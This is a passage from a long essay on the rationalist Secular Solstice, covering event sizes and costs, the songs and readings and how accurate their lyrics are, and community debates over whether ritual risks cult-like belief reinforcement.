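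One attendee thought a warning wasn't enough. In a comment on the retrospective, they compared the organisers to someone who takes a friend to do something likely to injure them, then leaves the friend to get to hospital alone. They guessed, from a few conversations, that about a tenth of the audience came away worse off. Arnold found only one feedback form that mentioned helping distressed people afterwards, and this attendee had probably written it. The two agreed that organisers should do more for people after the dark part. The attendee wanted something within the ceremony, like the handshake of peace at a Catholic mass, while Arnold thought first of better warnings and a better afterparty.

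A party can't suit everyone, though. After a funeral Arnold once ran, most people needed to chat and relax, but a few couldn't understand how anyone was having fun. In *Follow-through on Bay Solstice*, he asked for feedback on the 2025 event, especially from people it had alienated or left worse off, and even from those who had chosen not to come.

### A theatre or a living room

Werbos's Washington Solstice for about 35 people cost around $550, or $16 a head. The organisers suggested a donation of $20, recovered about 80% of the cost and paid the rest themselves. The Bay Area's 2024 event needed about $35 a head to break even, according to Ronnie's Awesome List's *Bay Area Winter Solstice*. If all 490 seats were filled, the total would be roughly $17,000.

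Larger events also take much longer to prepare. Werbos allows three or four months for an event of 20 to 40 people and six months to nearly a year for a big one. Werbos's half-serious formula is that rehearsal time rises with the square of the number of musicians. Professionals can manage with a single rehearsal, and organisers in New York have often hired them. Werbos and mingyuan both prefer amateurs from the community, because the audience then watches its friends perform. After a year of organising amateurs, mingyuan thought it had been worth it but was very reluctant to do it again.

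A host with a dozen guests can do without musicians. *Retrospective on Copenhagen Secular Solstice 2025* describes an evening for 12 people around a table, with recorded music and a slideshow of lyrics controlled by a foot pedal. Guests took part in ways that a theatre audience doesn't have to. They lit candles while stating beliefs they cherished, though two accepted the host's offer to pass, and later put out the flames with their fingers. For one poem, the host left the opening of each verse for any willing guest to read. The first time, nobody spoke for five or ten seconds, but after that people began immediately.

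Of the three events in 2023, the Denver organiser found Washington's, with a few dozen people in a plain Quaker meeting house, the easiest to sing at and the only one that brought on tears. New York's, in a university auditorium, seemed impersonal, and a ten-minute intermission broke the mood. The Bay Area's was so polished that it felt like a service at a long-established church. These are one person's impressions, and an intermission need not break the mood. Boston takes its break before the serious half, and in 2019 Kaufman let it run to 26 minutes so that his children could get ready for bed without disturbing the sad songs.

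Arnold once wrote that the big New York Solstice was only an advertisement for the real one, which people should hold with close friends and family. Kaufman (2019) disagreed in *Big Community Solstice*, arguing that his family's Christmas already works well for atheists, but that they have nothing like a church service whose message they can believe, and a large Solstice fills that gap. Arnold replied that people need both a serious ritual and a warm evening with friends, and that whether one event can provide both depends on the group.

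But a big, polished event can discourage people from holding a small one. A reader in Israel who had thought of starting a Solstice there read mingyuan's retrospective and felt too intimidated to try. Arnold told them this was sad, because he had designed Solstice for small groups without much money, and he offered them a programme of his own that needs almost no preparation.

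## What do the songs and readings say?

Organisers choose from a large shared stock of songs and readings, but some pieces appear almost everywhere. *a simple sing along solstice*, a programme for hosts who want something easy, includes a count of how often songs appear in an online archive of past programmes. As of January 2025, "Brighter Than Today" was first with 38 uses and "Uplift", about human progress from stone tools to space, was second with 33. "Time Wrote the Rocks" had 19 and "Five Thousand Years" had 17.

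### Progress

Alex Federici's opening chant, "Bring the Light", is a brief history of ideas about the sun. The singers first address the sun in the language of old myths, telling it to drive its chariot or eat the sky, and then call it a crucible of pressure and heat. According to Secular Solstice, that line was surprisingly hard to write. Federici and Arnold thought "fusion" would sound out of place next to the myths, but they wanted people to notice that the lyrics had become literal. A later version does include "fusing matter". According to the online song collection's editors, no canonical version exists, because the verses vary and singers change the tune.

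"Brighter Than Today" begins with a woman shivering in the cold, who strikes a stone in anger and sees a spark. The others tell her that she isn't fit to control such a force, but she lights a torch anyway. The second verse runs from the wheel and the plough to atoms and the electricity of the heart, and the song ends with people rising to the stars. Although the story shows continuing progress, the chorus says only that tomorrow can be brighter. The song collection warns organisers that they meddle with the song at their peril.

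Jeffrey Heninger, a Christian who went to the Berkeley event in 2023 and wrote several posts about it, thought the first verse disparaged people who warn about a new technology. That is an odd thing for a room full of AI safety researchers to sing, since many of them think AI companies aren't fit to control what they are building. Heninger also heard a dig at religion. Tchetchetkine, the creative lead, thought he was basically right about that, but wouldn't change a verse people were so attached to.

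Boston's older version avoids the first problem, apparently by accident. *Brighter Than Today Versions* (jefftk, 2023) sets the two texts side by side. In Boston's, the others only cry "heresy", which makes the criticism of religion more obvious, but nobody questions whether the woman can control the fire.

Arnold had a larger worry about the songs on progress. In a speech at the 2015 New York event, he admitted that together they misleadingly implied that farming had simply lifted people out of misery. Farming did produce more food per person, which supported toolmakers and thinkers, but also soldiers and empires. The average farmer worked longer hours than a hunter-gatherer, ate a narrower diet, and caught new diseases from living close to animals. Arnold had known this for two years and done nothing about it, because the songs were good and a more accurate story was hard to tell. He still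 hadn't solved the problem, and "Brighter Than Today" still tells a cheerful story of progress from the plough to the atom.

Speeches can be more exact. In Berkeley in 2023, a speaker who was expecting a child compared childbirth in the past with childbirth now. About one birth in a hundred used to kill the mother, compared with about one in 3,000 now, and the share of children who die before adulthood has fallen from half to about 4%. Heninger, who disliked much of the programme, wrote "Yay!" in *My Detailed Notes & Commentary from Secular Solstice* (2024), which covers nearly every item of the evening.

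Heninger was much less happy with "The Circle", Taylor Smith's song about moral progress, in which concern spreads from family to neighbours, strangers, animals, computers and people not yet born. He argued that history shows no such steady expansion. Some societies have no concept of a neighbour, and concern for distant descendants may even have fallen as people came to care less about kinship. He added that even if we could predict future morals, that wouldn't be a reason to adopt them now. These are good objections if the song is read as a history of ethics, but most of its verses are questions, such as whether "we" will bring the stranger in, so it can also be read as a proposal.

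### A universe that doesn't care

"Beyond the Reach of God" is one of the main readings for the dark part. Yudkowsky wrote the essay in 2008 as part of a longer argument about AI. Arnold shortened it for speaking and cut much of that context to bring out the part he thought mattered to everyone. He explains on Secular Solstice that the reading is for atheists, who may not have fully grasped what kind of world they live in. It isn't meant to talk believers out of their faith.

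The speaker remembers believing as a child in a God who doesn't do everything for people but would step in at some level of horror, just as parents who want a self-reliant child still won't let a toddler be run over. Even someone who built a simulated universe to torture the minds inside it couldn't escape this God, who could reach in and alter the computer. But the question of what would happen in a universe with certain starting conditions and rules has a mathematical answer, and not even God can change it. So one can describe a universe where anything may happen to people and nobody will intervene, and Yudkowsky thinks we live in one.

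The thought experiment can't establish that last step, since describing such a universe doesn't show that ours is like it. It is aimed at people who already believe ours is but haven't changed their expectations. Someone who gave up on God years ago may still feel that human extinction is too awful to be allowed. Arnold said in 2015 that the essay was really about the neutrality of the laws of physics, and that he would be happy if, in 50 years, Solstice no longer mentioned God, provided it made the same point in other ways.

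Werbos (2022), in *Solstice in 2022 (DC)*, lists an uncaring universe among the beliefs that Solstice affirms, and adds that people who disagree are welcome. Werbos responds to the bleakness by saying that people who are alone in the universe still have each other. Boston's programme for *Winter Solstice 2024* (2024) also moves from bleakness to companionship. An adapted Stephen Sondheim song, "No One Is Alone", followed "Beyond the Reach of God". Next came Jai Dhyani's "Defiance", in which the speaker says that the universe is cold and the audience answers, "But we are not." When the speaker says that smallpox killed 500 million people, the audience answers that people destroyed it.

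The audience also says that poverty and malaria claim fewer people every year. This wasn't true in 2020, when the pandemic pushed both numbers up. The error is small, but it matters more than it would in a carol because "Defiance" gets its force from sounding like a list of facts. In the safer ending, the speaker admits that "we may lose", and the audience promises to try anyway because there isn't anyone else.

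Some readings apply the idea to a particular danger. Arnold had just moved to Berkeley when he wrote *Eternal Winter, Endless Light*, a speech for December 2017. That year North Korea tested a warhead of more than 100 kilotons and had missiles that could reach the US west coast. He told the audience that passing on knowledge takes mentors, curious children who will challenge them, and a future.

### Death

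At the second New York Solstice, in 2012, Arnold waited until the last candle was out and then told the audience about his grandmother. The speech, "A Moment of Darkness", is probably the best example of the personal story he recommends for this point in the evening. His grandmother had lost her mobility, then her memory, and finally almost all her ability to make decisions. He had stopped thinking of her as a person. One day in hospital he got bored of holding her hand and said he was going to find his mother. She squeezed his hand and said, "No, stay." He was humiliated to realise that she still wanted to be loved.

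At her funeral he was grateful to say the Lord's Prayer with a hundred people who all knew the words. He didn't believe the prayer, though, and wanted words that were just as familiar and also true. Grieving people have no energy for new ideas, so a community has to learn its funeral texts before it needs them. Several of his friends had lost someone that autumn, and he felt that the New York group wasn't ready.

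Arnold then went back over his grandmother's life. She had done research on diabetes and raised five children, and chemotherapy had given her more than another decade after she first developed cancer. Two dozen relatives could reach her house each Christmas thanks to planes and snowploughs. He ended the speech by praising the people in the room, some of whom were working on poverty or on human survival, but he didn't promise that any of them would succeed.

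Many rationalists hold that death is always bad and that people should try to abolish it. This is a central idea of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome ageing, death and other human limits. Arnold agreed that death is bad but thought the community's obsession with ending it could do harm. He would rather have prevented his grandmother's decline than her death. One reader still thought the speech made opposition to death sound like a condition of membership, and asked him to keep the rituals only about rationality. Another doubted that living forever would be good for humanity. A third replied that people should be able to choose if and when they die.

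In 2015 Arnold asked LessWrong for a poem about death that hundreds of people could learn and say together, whatever they thought of transhumanism. He wanted it to be short, fairly well known and, ideally, about memory. Readers proposed Robert Frost's "Nothing Gold Can Stay", which is easy to recite, and Dylan Thomas's "Do Not Go Gentle into That Good Night", which Arnold doubted would help everyone at an actual funeral. They also proposed Edna St. Vincent Millay's "Dirge Without Music" (1928). Millay accepts that everyone will die but refuses to approve of it, and ends with "And I am not resigned." A Solstice song has a similar title, "Not Resigned". The phrase suits a mixed audience because people can refuse to be resigned to death without expecting anyone to cure it.

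*Songs Stay Sung*, by Zoe Mulford and Windborne, offers the quieter consolation that although everything ends, it will always be true that people loved and sang. In Berkeley in 2023, it came at the turn from darkness to light. Heninger was surprised that it sounded like the philosopher Spinoza, who, as Heninger understood him, thought the past is as real as the present. He at first took the song to be the programme's whole answer to death, but Tchetchetkine intended the programme as a series of reflections that didn't have to agree.

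### The far future

Yudkowsky's essay "The Gift We Give to Tomorrow", also from 2008, asks how evolution, which feels nothing, could have produced creatures that love. Arnold shortened it and turned the ending into a fairy tale about lovers "created by something that did not love", who lived when all of civilisation was one planet called Earth. The storyteller evidently lives in a time when civilisation is much larger. At the first two New York Solstices, this was the last reading before the final candle went out, so people sat in the dark having just heard that somebody survives. In Boston in 2024, it came just after "Brighter Than Today" instead, where it sounds more like a hope than a last comfort.

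"Five Thousand Years" usually comes near the end. Arnold wrote it as the finale of the 2013 New York event, whose programme describes it as a song about "the future we can build". Heninger noted that it consists mostly of questions about what kind of world people want, with some mention of immortality and settling space. The questions make it easy for people with different hopes to sing together. He thought they also made the song less candid, and that the public ought to know if people who influence AI hope to upload minds or take the sun apart.

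"Somebody Will", by the novelist and historian Ada Palmer, is about people who won't see the future they are working for. The singer longs to go to Mars and never will, but can teach a student, clerk in an office that funds a telescope, or staff a bookshop that sells the right journal. Of all the songs, it may be the closest to Arnold's difficulty caring about results he might not live to see. In Boston, Daniel Speyer's reading "Well, Will Somebody?" followed it.

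Arnold had the most trouble with the song "Singularity." The title refers to a point at which technology, usually AI, transforms the world faster than anyone can predict. At the first Solstice, everyone stood up, waved their arms and belted out the chorus. Arnold loved it and found it slightly terrifying. One guest told him anonymously that it had felt like worshipping the Singularity. Arnold was also worried, both about the group's sanity and about how it would look to newcomers.

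He considered dropping any song that was too specific about an uncertain future. But he thought that general praise of science or humanism wasn't a satisfying answer to death and extinction, and that the strongest images came from particular ideas. The song stayed in use. In 2019 the host introduced the future it describes as probably false, which seems a good solution.

### A litany for unwelcome answers

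Rationalists also have litanies, short texts that people say aloud, often in unison, to rehearse a habit of thought rather than to make a claim about the world. The best known is Yudkowsky's Litany of Tarski, named after the logician Alfred Tarski, who pointed out that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. The speaker picks a question and says that they desire to believe the answer is yes if it is yes, and no if it is no. The last line is "Let me not become attached to beliefs I may not want."

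Suppose the question is whether AI will wipe out humanity this century. The speaker says:

- If AI will wipe out humanity this century, I desire to believe that it will.
- If AI will not wipe out humanity this century, I desire to believe that it will not.

Saying both sentences is useful because it shows the speaker which one is harder to say. Someone who has just had a baby may want to hurry past the first. Someone who has worked on AI safety for ten years, and who gets their salary and friends through that work, may find the second surprisingly uncomfortable. The speaker should then imagine living in each of the two worlds and ask what they would do there. Once both worlds seem bearable, the speaker has less reason to avoid evidence for either.

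The litany contains no evidence, and nobody can yet check the answer to this question. A careful speaker would also have to want their p(doom) to be 5% if the evidence supports 5%, and 50% if it supports 50%. Arnold warned in 2011 that the words are useless unless people really consider both possibilities and prepare themselves for them, and a crowd of five hundred can easily recite the words without doing either.

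In *Singing Up The Sun*, Newman jokes that people once sang all night to make the sun rise, and that it has never let them down. A note for organisers objects to a line in the song about what people "have to believe", and suggests correcting it by following the song with a Litany of Tarski about whether the change people make is real.

### Kings, continents and commonwealths

The highest-voted post in LessWrong's index of writing about Solstice, *Constellations are Younger than Continents* (2023), corrects a lyric. In "Bold Orion", by Leo Kretzner and Jon Bell, the constellation has watched the rise and fall of "kings and continents". Heninger heard the song in Berkeley in December 2023 and liked it a lot, but his post explains why the line can't be true.

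Stars like the sun last for billions of years, and continents change over tens or hundreds of millions. But a constellation is only a pattern of stars as seen from Earth, and because the stars move at different speeds, most patterns change within tens or hundreds of thousands of years. Orion will last longer than most because many of its bright stars formed together and are travelling together. Even so, those stars are at most about 12 million years old, and most will burn out before they reach 20 million.

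Readers enjoyed this a great deal. Members of the choir suggested glaciers, fjords and pyramids as replacements. One reader tried to defend the original as a reference to the changing fortunes of continents, such as Europe's rise to power over Africa. Another criticized "Time Wrote the Rocks" for its "countless aeons", because geologists have counted exactly four eons and put the age of the Earth at about 4.54 billion years. Someone replied that rational ritual means giving up pretty things that aren't true, but also being willing to "chill out" about an obvious metaphor.

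A year later, the Washington organisers had people sing "kings and commonwealths", and explained the change aloud. In their notes on *Bold Orion* in the song collection, they also point out that the song is set in early autumn, since Orion isn't in the east at midnight on the solstice. Arnold had once estimated that the community takes about two years to notice a mistake and change a tradition. This change took one year, although the lyrics in the collection still have "continents".

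Some corrections turn out to be wrong. Heninger thought "Song of the Artesian Water", in which drillers go down thousands of feet, was bad geology, because artesian wells are usually shallow and need special conditions. He then found that an Australian poet wrote the words, and that Australia has the largest and deepest artesian basin in the world.

"Time Wrote the Rocks" had already changed more. It began as "Word of God", which contrasts a Bible written by people with rocks written by God. Arnold used it unchanged in 2011. He liked it and took "God" as a metaphor for the universe, though the word reminded him of a culture that wasn't his. Others disliked the metaphor more strongly. Organisers later rewrote the song to focus on scientific progress, with the original songwriter's knowledge. Arnold's main reason was that the old version kept attention on the conflict between science and religion.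 In 2015 he told the New York audience that a holiday meant to last 100 years couldn't be about other people's mistakes. The new version didn't fully satisfy Heninger, who still heard an attack on the Bible and thought it ignored the many Christians who accept an ancient Earth.

### How true does a song have to be?

Heninger thinks people should judge a song as strictly as a talk. At religious services, he has seen people argue over a controversial doctrine in a talk but smile and sing along to the same doctrine in a song. Including a song also shows everyone that respected members of the community find its message acceptable.

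Heninger's main example was "The Great Transhumanist Future", by a writer known as Alicorn. In it, a coder takes the sun apart within 20 years using "some big old computer". Heninger took this as a call to speed up AI. Tchetchetkine strongly disagreed, arguing that a character's opinion isn't the author's and that the host had introduced the song as one possible future. Tchetchetkine had wanted to change a line to say that people "may" flourish instead of "will", but Alicorn preferred to keep "will" to match the rest of the song.

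They also disagreed about Speyer's "I Have Seen the Tops of Clouds". The song recalls that the physicist Lord Kelvin thought steel could never fly, and hopes for a similar mistake in the "proofs we'll all die". Tchetchetkine didn't believe any such proof exists, but kept the line because the song was close enough to Tchetchetkine's own beliefs. Songs have to rhyme and scan, so they can't be as precise as prose. The speeches Tchetchetkine wrote were the only parts of the programme their author fully agreed with, and perhaps not even all of those.

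Heninger offered to find people to rewrite the lines he objected to. But finding a rhyme is only part of the difficulty, because many people know the songs by heart and get upset when the words change. When Tchetchetkine changed one word of "What a Wonderful World", so that today's babies "may" learn more than the singer will ever know, a lot of people commented on the change.

"Close enough" is a reasonable standard for a line of verse, but it should apply to what the audience is likely to believe afterwards as well as to what the organiser believes. By that test "countless aeons" is fine, because nobody will take it literally. "Continents" could mislead a few people and was easy to fix. The story about farming was a more serious fault, even though it is hard to find a false line in it, because a whole audience could leave with the wrong idea of history. Rewording a line won't fix that,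 but a host can correct it in two sentences before the song. Lines about the future are different, since nobody can check them yet. A singer who isn't sure that people will flourish has good reason to prefer "may", which fits the tune just as well.

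## Should people who prize clear thinking hold rituals?

After Arnold posted his report on the first Solstice in December 2011, one reader who felt a few twinges of worry was surprised to be among the harshest critics. They had expected about half the comments to come from people afraid that LessWrong was becoming a cult, but most readers loved the idea. The response was cooler a year later. LessWrong's index of Solstice posts lists the 2011 report with a score of 143 and 180 comments, and the 2012 report with a score of 30 and 200 comments.

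Neither number is a good measure of how many people objected. Some critics wrote to Arnold privately or used an anonymous feedback box, and others probably just stopped reading. In the 2012 report he asked anyone who was "weirded out" to speak up so that he could at least count them.

### Singing a belief for ten years

The worried reader from 2011 asked people to imagine that the community had sung a catchy song about one of its central ideas every winter for ten years, and then learned that the idea was wrong. Some people, the reader argued, would surely want to keep the song for the sake of tradition. Another reader had often made this point to Catholics and was alarmed not to have thought of it in this case.

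Arnold replied that the first rule in his ritual book required people to re-evaluate every ritual each year and change at least one that nobody had changed before. But rituals work by repetition, and a third reader thought compulsory changes would ruin them. They suggested using only well-settled ideas and holding a solemn ceremony to discard any that proved false. They also believed that rationalists could give themselves over to the emotion and be level-headed again by the time they were in the car park. When someone called this overconfident, the reader conceded it might be.

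In 2012 Said Achmiz, who had been to one or two New York meetups, objected to using ritual to plant ideas deep in anyone's mind, even good ideas. The organiser of a similar event in Columbus, Ohio, who posted as daenerys, had defended the practice, arguing that agreeing with an idea doesn't make people act on it. Daenerys wanted the litanies about valuing truth to go as deep as possible. Achmiz wanted them to go only as deep as the evidence for their truth and usefulness justified. That standard is sensible, but it's hard to see how anyone could adjust a recitation to meet it.

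Scott Alexander, who then posted as Yvain, travelled from Maryland for the 2012 event. He distinguished brainwashing, which changes people's beliefs, from inspiration, which helps them live up to the beliefs they have. He thought his earlier self would have approved of everything in the ritual, and that simple brainwashing couldn't pass this test. It is a good test of whether a ritual has converted somebody. But the reader of 2011 was worried about people who already believe something and will one day need to stop, and those people would pass the test every year.

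Arnold defended the ritual by arguing that one night of song matters very little compared with what the community does all year, and that anyone worried about reinforcement should start with the endless discussion of the Singularity. Constantly talking about an idea trains people to think it important, and a steady stream of news about it makes it seem more likely. He was probably right about the proportions, but the people who sing are mostly the same people who talk, so the song adds to the effect of the talk. Ritual could therefore still do harm, even though his comparison shows that it isn't the community's biggest problem.

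### Yudkowsky as scripture

One reader found most of the first Solstice no stranger than a university graduation or a memorial. But the readings from Lovecraft and the Sequences set off their "cult sensors" because they seemed to take the place of a sacred text. Arnold had announced "a reading from the Sequences of Eliezer", in the wording of a church service. Achmiz thought treating the essays as sermons was entirely the wrong lesson to take from them.

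Arnold asked Achmiz to stop using the word "ritual" and say which parts of the evening were objectionable. Arnold listed many parts to consider, from singing in groups to changing the lighting for emotional effect. Achmiz disliked both, but objected to candles only if they were scented. Achmiz thought reading favourite authors aloud at a party could even be fun if people discussed the passages afterwards, but objected to reading them only to produce a feeling.

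This complaint is more precise than the one about scripture, and the replies didn't really answer it. Alexander compared the evening to a graduation, where people sing, somebody talks about the school's values, and everyone goes home encouraged, but nobody argues with the speaker at a graduation either. The other defence is that Yudkowsky supplied only a small part of the evening. The 2012 programme had more than 40 items, most of them songs, including some from the computer game *Portal* and the television series *Firefly*. The Litany of Tarski appeared several times, partly as a running joke, and one version was about whether reciting the litany was valuable. Arnold leaned towards thinking that it wasn't, and that it was merely harmless and fun.

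Arnold shared the concern about relying on one author, and Achmiz admitted that it was hard to avoid Yudkowsky when his writing was so good. After a later Bay Area Solstice, one attendee still complained that important speeches had come straight from the previous year's programme and, before that, from the Sequences, and asked whether anyone had learned anything new. People do now discuss the programmes, though not at the event itself. Heninger's general criticisms of the 2023 Berkeley event, posted three months later, have 60 comments.

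### The cult objection

A newcomer who had never been to a meetup found the first Solstice surprisingly cultish, and a regular at meetups expected most outsiders to agree. Another reader, who had followed LessWrong for years, vowed never to send anyone a link to the site. In 2012, someone who promoted the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs reasoning workshops, said from experience that prominent posts like Arnold's put many people off.

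Arnold thought this an acceptable drawback. He expected the group to lose some "smart cynics" but attract "smart idealists", and he thought people losing their religion might find it easier to let go if they didn't also have to give up singing together. When anything odd happened at a New York meetup, the regulars would assure newcomers that the group wasn't a cult. The newcomers laughed, perhaps nervously, and kept coming. Arnold also told colleagues about his plans for a Lovecraftian ceremony, and a couple of them asked questions and seemed to respect him more for it.

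His evidence was weak because he could only observe the people who stayed. He also didn't expect his interested colleagues to come to a meetup. Achmiz, whom the rituals were pushing away, didn't fit his description of a cynic and said so.

When Arnold weighed the cynics against the idealists, he also left out a risk that he had said people should work hard to prevent. Rationalists call it "evaporative cooling". When a group's doubters leave, the people who remain are on average more convinced, so the next doubter finds it harder to stay. If ritual mainly repels sceptics, a group that replaces each of them with an enthusiast stays the same size but becomes worse at noticing its mistakes.

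Several readers pointed out that an annual ceremony isn't enough to make a group a cult, which would also need something like pressure to hand over large sums of money. One argued that a group that openly worries about being a cult probably isn't one. Somebody answered that the early followers of the novelist Ayn Rand, who preached individualism, jokingly called themselves "The Collective", so a group can joke about the problem and still have it. Arnold was more afraid of the ordinary ways in which organisations become insular, because people have no creepy ritual to alert them.

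In a note added in 2016, he partly accepted the concern about appearances. He wrote that ritual was reasonable for the LessWrong community, but that related organisations with more need to protect their public image should have no connection with it.

### Pressure to take part

Friends deciding whether to play a board game can suggest something else, and they can have the same discussion next week. Achmiz argued that a ritual ends this discussion, because people hold it as what the group does, and anyone who stays away is declining something that defines the group. Another commenter said that people who skip the bonding ritual may conclude that they don't much care about being members, rather than just that they don't much like the activity, as they might after skipping board games.

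Alexander replied that the organisers had advertised the event as a ritual and had kept the Sunday free of ritual for people who only wanted to meet. Many guests, some of them from California, had come because of the ritual, and without it there would have been no gathering of that size. Skipping it didn't mark anyone as an outsider either. Of LessWrong's ten leading contributors at the time, only Alexander and the writer Alicorn went, and a community would find it difficult to shun the other eight, who included Yudkowsky. Another guest had stayed silent for some of the songs and felt perfectly comfortable.

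The Sunday didn't fully solve the problem. One commenter who came only that day reported feeling left out because the others had spent Saturday getting to know each other and then bonding. The commenter admitted to exaggerating slightly, but the account is easy to believe.

A smaller argument, about saying grace, ended better. Julia Wise, who was at the 2012 event, was used to a silent grace of about three breaths before meals, and liked having the chance to look around at everyone. Achmiz asked whether she would be happy to do it while the others ate and talked. She said she sometimes did, but enjoyed it more when everyone joined in. Achmiz thought this could easily lead to making people feel that they were offending the group by not taking part. Wise promised to watch for this, and they agreed that the rest was a matter of taste.

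Alexander also accepted that "community building" made the ritual sound exclusionary. He stopped using it as a justification and proposed inviting people to "come and sing and feel emotions" instead. But rewording the invitation doesn't make the ritual easier to skip. According to *Registrations Open for 2024 NYC Secular Solstice*, that year's Rationalist Megameetup ran from the evening of 13 December to the morning of 16 December, with Solstice on the 14th. A visitor who skipped the ceremony would spend the main evening of the weekend apart from nearly everyone they had come to see. The organisers also describe Solstice as a holiday for people "comfortable with uncomfortable truths", so those who stay away may seem unwilling to face such truths.

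The replies show that no one has to attend, but some people evidently can't stay away every year and still feel just as much a part of the group.

### Why not just have a party?

A British reader of Arnold's second post cringed at the thought of earnest "rationalists" inventing their own rituals, and suggested a party where people could read or sing if they felt like it. Achmiz made a similar suggestion the next year. A holiday party on the same date every December would also be a tradition.

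Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong user, answered that people have a built-in sense of the sacred, which many of them find wonderful. Sotala argued that atheists feel it too, and have no reason to give it up because it is associated with religion. Achmiz knew the feeling well, most recently from watching Carl Sagan's television series *Cosmos*, but was objecting to sharing it with a crowd, which Achmiz found frightening, and disliked protests and spectator sports for the same reason. Alexander agreed that people can experience the sacred alone, but compared this to having sex alone, which he said isn't the same as having it with someone else.

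The most practical answer came from a participant who made friends slowly and wouldn't have travelled to New York just to hang out. Death and hope are hard to bring up in casual conversation, but a ritual brings them up for everyone and makes them easier to talk about afterwards. That year Arnold told a dark room about his grandmother's last months, and people cried and held each other. Telling the same story at an ordinary party would probably have spoiled the mood.

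Alexander thought his culture was already too good at mocking self-importance. He was most impressed that Arnold had resisted the urge to pretend the ritual was all ironic. The complaint that the evening lacked humour seems to have come from reading about it, since Arnold tends to write seriously but is silly in person. One guest remembered the evening as more playful than solemn.

So a party is enough for people who want company, but it doesn't replace what the others came for. When pressed to explain what that was, Alexander abandoned both group bonding and the sacred as explanations. He said he just liked rituals, about as much as he liked fantasy role-playing games, and couldn't say why. This persuaded Achmiz more than the theories had. Achmiz loved role-playing games, had been astonished to learn how many rationalists enjoyed ritual, and had suspected that the talk of cohesion was a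 rationalisation. Achmiz concluded that people who like ritual should do it without claiming that every group needs it.

### What Arnold was afraid of

Arnold took the dangers more seriously than many of his supporters did. In his second post of 2011, he wrote that ritual reinforces whatever ideas it carries, including false ones. Even a true idea can set off a happy death spiral, Yudkowsky's term for admiration that feeds on itself until criticism stops. Believers then give the idea far more time than it deserves. Arnold hoped people would review the rituals and even parody songs whose ideas had failed, but he warned that a review done out of duty would be worthless.

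He also distinguished people who come for a jolly evening, and mostly go home unchanged, from people who, like him, use ritual on purpose to change themselves. He considered the second use riskier, and perhaps riskiest for someone who thinks they have a good reason to do it.

He also feared a tradition that survives only to perpetuate itself. He thought this unlikely, and no more a danger of ritual than of any large undertaking, since companies, unions and political movements can all outlive their purpose. He said the warning sign would be people wanting more members for reasons other than improving the community, such as making money or treating growth as a goal in itself. One reader replied that some people on LessWrong already treated growth that way. Less than two years later, Arnold was trying to fill an 800-seat auditorium, partly to get strangers to take existential risk seriously.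 That purpose goes beyond growth, but it isn't quite improving the community. He had said that an organisation that needs new people has to stay close to the edge.

### Five safeguards

Under the same post, a commenter proposed five rules, all based on things that had gone wrong in other communities:

- **Truth comes first.** People may stay silent during any part of a song or recitation that they think untrue, or depart from the script to say something important. Nobody may hold this against them or demand an explanation. If people often depart from a script, someone should rewrite it.
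- **Beliefs can change.** A ceremony marks what a person believes now. It can't bind them to go on believing it.
- **Nobody may abuse power.** The commenter allowed no excuses.
- **No intoxicant is compulsory.** People should be able to refuse a drink without anyone noticing. A meeting centred on a drug should have no regular date, so that regulars don't attend by default.
- **Reality outranks symbols.** A stupid act remains stupid however well it fits the ceremony. If a guest is allergic to the symbolic food, the allergy wins.

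Arnold called this a good starting point. Another reader thought any list was dangerous, because people might assume that whatever it didn't forbid was allowed. The reader suggested appointing moderators to check each ritual against a list that its designers had never seen.

### Deciding in daylight

From 2012, Arnold opened each edition of the *Solstice Book of Traditions* with a disclaimer. In December 2018 he posted it to LessWrong as "On Rationalist Solstice and Epistemic Caution" so that people could read it before attending. By then he thought that ritual distorts people's beliefs less than ordinary exposure to their friends' beliefs, an influence that nearly everyone accepts without a thought. He still wanted organisers and guests to be careful.

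The post's main addition was a decision for each guest to make in advance. Arnold defined a ritual as a symbolic action that transforms a person in some way. He asked people to consider, "in the light of day", whether the ideas in Solstice seemed true and good enough to reinforce with emotional tricks. If they weren't sure, he said they should at least trust that the experience would be worthwhile. This improves on Alexander's test, which he applied only after going through the ritual.

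To make the decision possible, Arnold listed what Solstice takes for granted:

- Evidence and rational inquiry are the best tools for understanding the world.
- The universe is neutral, and physics is indifferent to suffering.
- People are right to have opinions about how the world should change.
- Each person has the potential to help, though perhaps not yet.
- Some more specific claims also hold. Civilisation could end, AI is possible and will probably transform the future, and death is bad.
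- The universe doesn't begrudge people their dreams.

Arnold wanted the most specific claims to have the vaguest lyrics, and he told organisers to be ready to discard any factual claim, even if the line was pretty. The post's definition of ritual has changed. A comment quotes an earlier version in which every ritual involved a sacrifice. When a reader doubted this, Arnold suggested that "costly signalling" might be the better term. The current definition mentions neither sacrifice nor costly signalling.

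He also wrote that nobody can force a ritual experience, and that a ritual people don't believe in may leave them feeling alienated. Raemon's LessWrong entry on ritual quotes a similar view from the book *Secular Wholeness*, that an act becomes a ritual only when a person understands its meaning and willingly assents to it. On that view, someone who sings only because the whole row is singing is just following a custom. This is a good reason for organisers not to push anyone to take part, but it doesn't remove the pressure people feel to join in when everyone around them does.

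The daylight decision has practical limits too. Guests can weigh Arnold's general assumptions but not a speech they haven't seen, and he couldn't promise that every organiser shared his intentions. The decision also depends on people finding the post, which has six comments on LessWrong, though others may have read it without commenting.

### Whether the safeguards survived

No central body could have enforced the five rules, and organisers don't seem to have adopted them formally. But later events reflect some of them.

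Some solstice gatherings make it easier to stay silent than others. The Copenhagen host let guests pass when their turn came to speak, and two did. Boston's organisers warn newcomers to expect social pressure to sing. The warning is honest and helps people decide whether to come, but it is also an admission that staying silent takes some effort.

Organisers have often revised the songs, as they did with the continents in "Bold Orion". But the reader who predicted in 2011 that people would cling to a song for tradition's sake was nearly right. Tchetchetkine kept the dig at religion in "Brighter Than Today" because people were so attached to the verse. The problem with that verse was its tone, whereas the reader imagined the community giving up a central belief and having to give up its song as well. That would be the hardest test of the rule, and it hasn't happened yet.

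Alcohol is optional, and Arnold advises closing the bar before the mood darkens, which is a little more than the commenter asked for. Abuse of power is the hardest concern to verify, because programmes and retrospectives would be unlikely to record it. Local control and frequent changes of creative lead give any one person less power to abuse, but they also leave a guest with a complaint no higher body to take it to.

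The clearest success is the rule that reality takes priority over symbols. Singing together in a crowded room is much of the event's appeal, but the organisers gave it up in December 2020 because of the pandemic.

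## Is it for all nonbelievers or only for rationalists?

Nearly everyone in those arguments about ritual already read LessWrong. Between 2013 and 2015, Arnold also tried to win over humanists and atheists who had never heard of the site. He later decided that the effort had mostly failed. People still disagree about who Solstice is for.

### Courting the humanists

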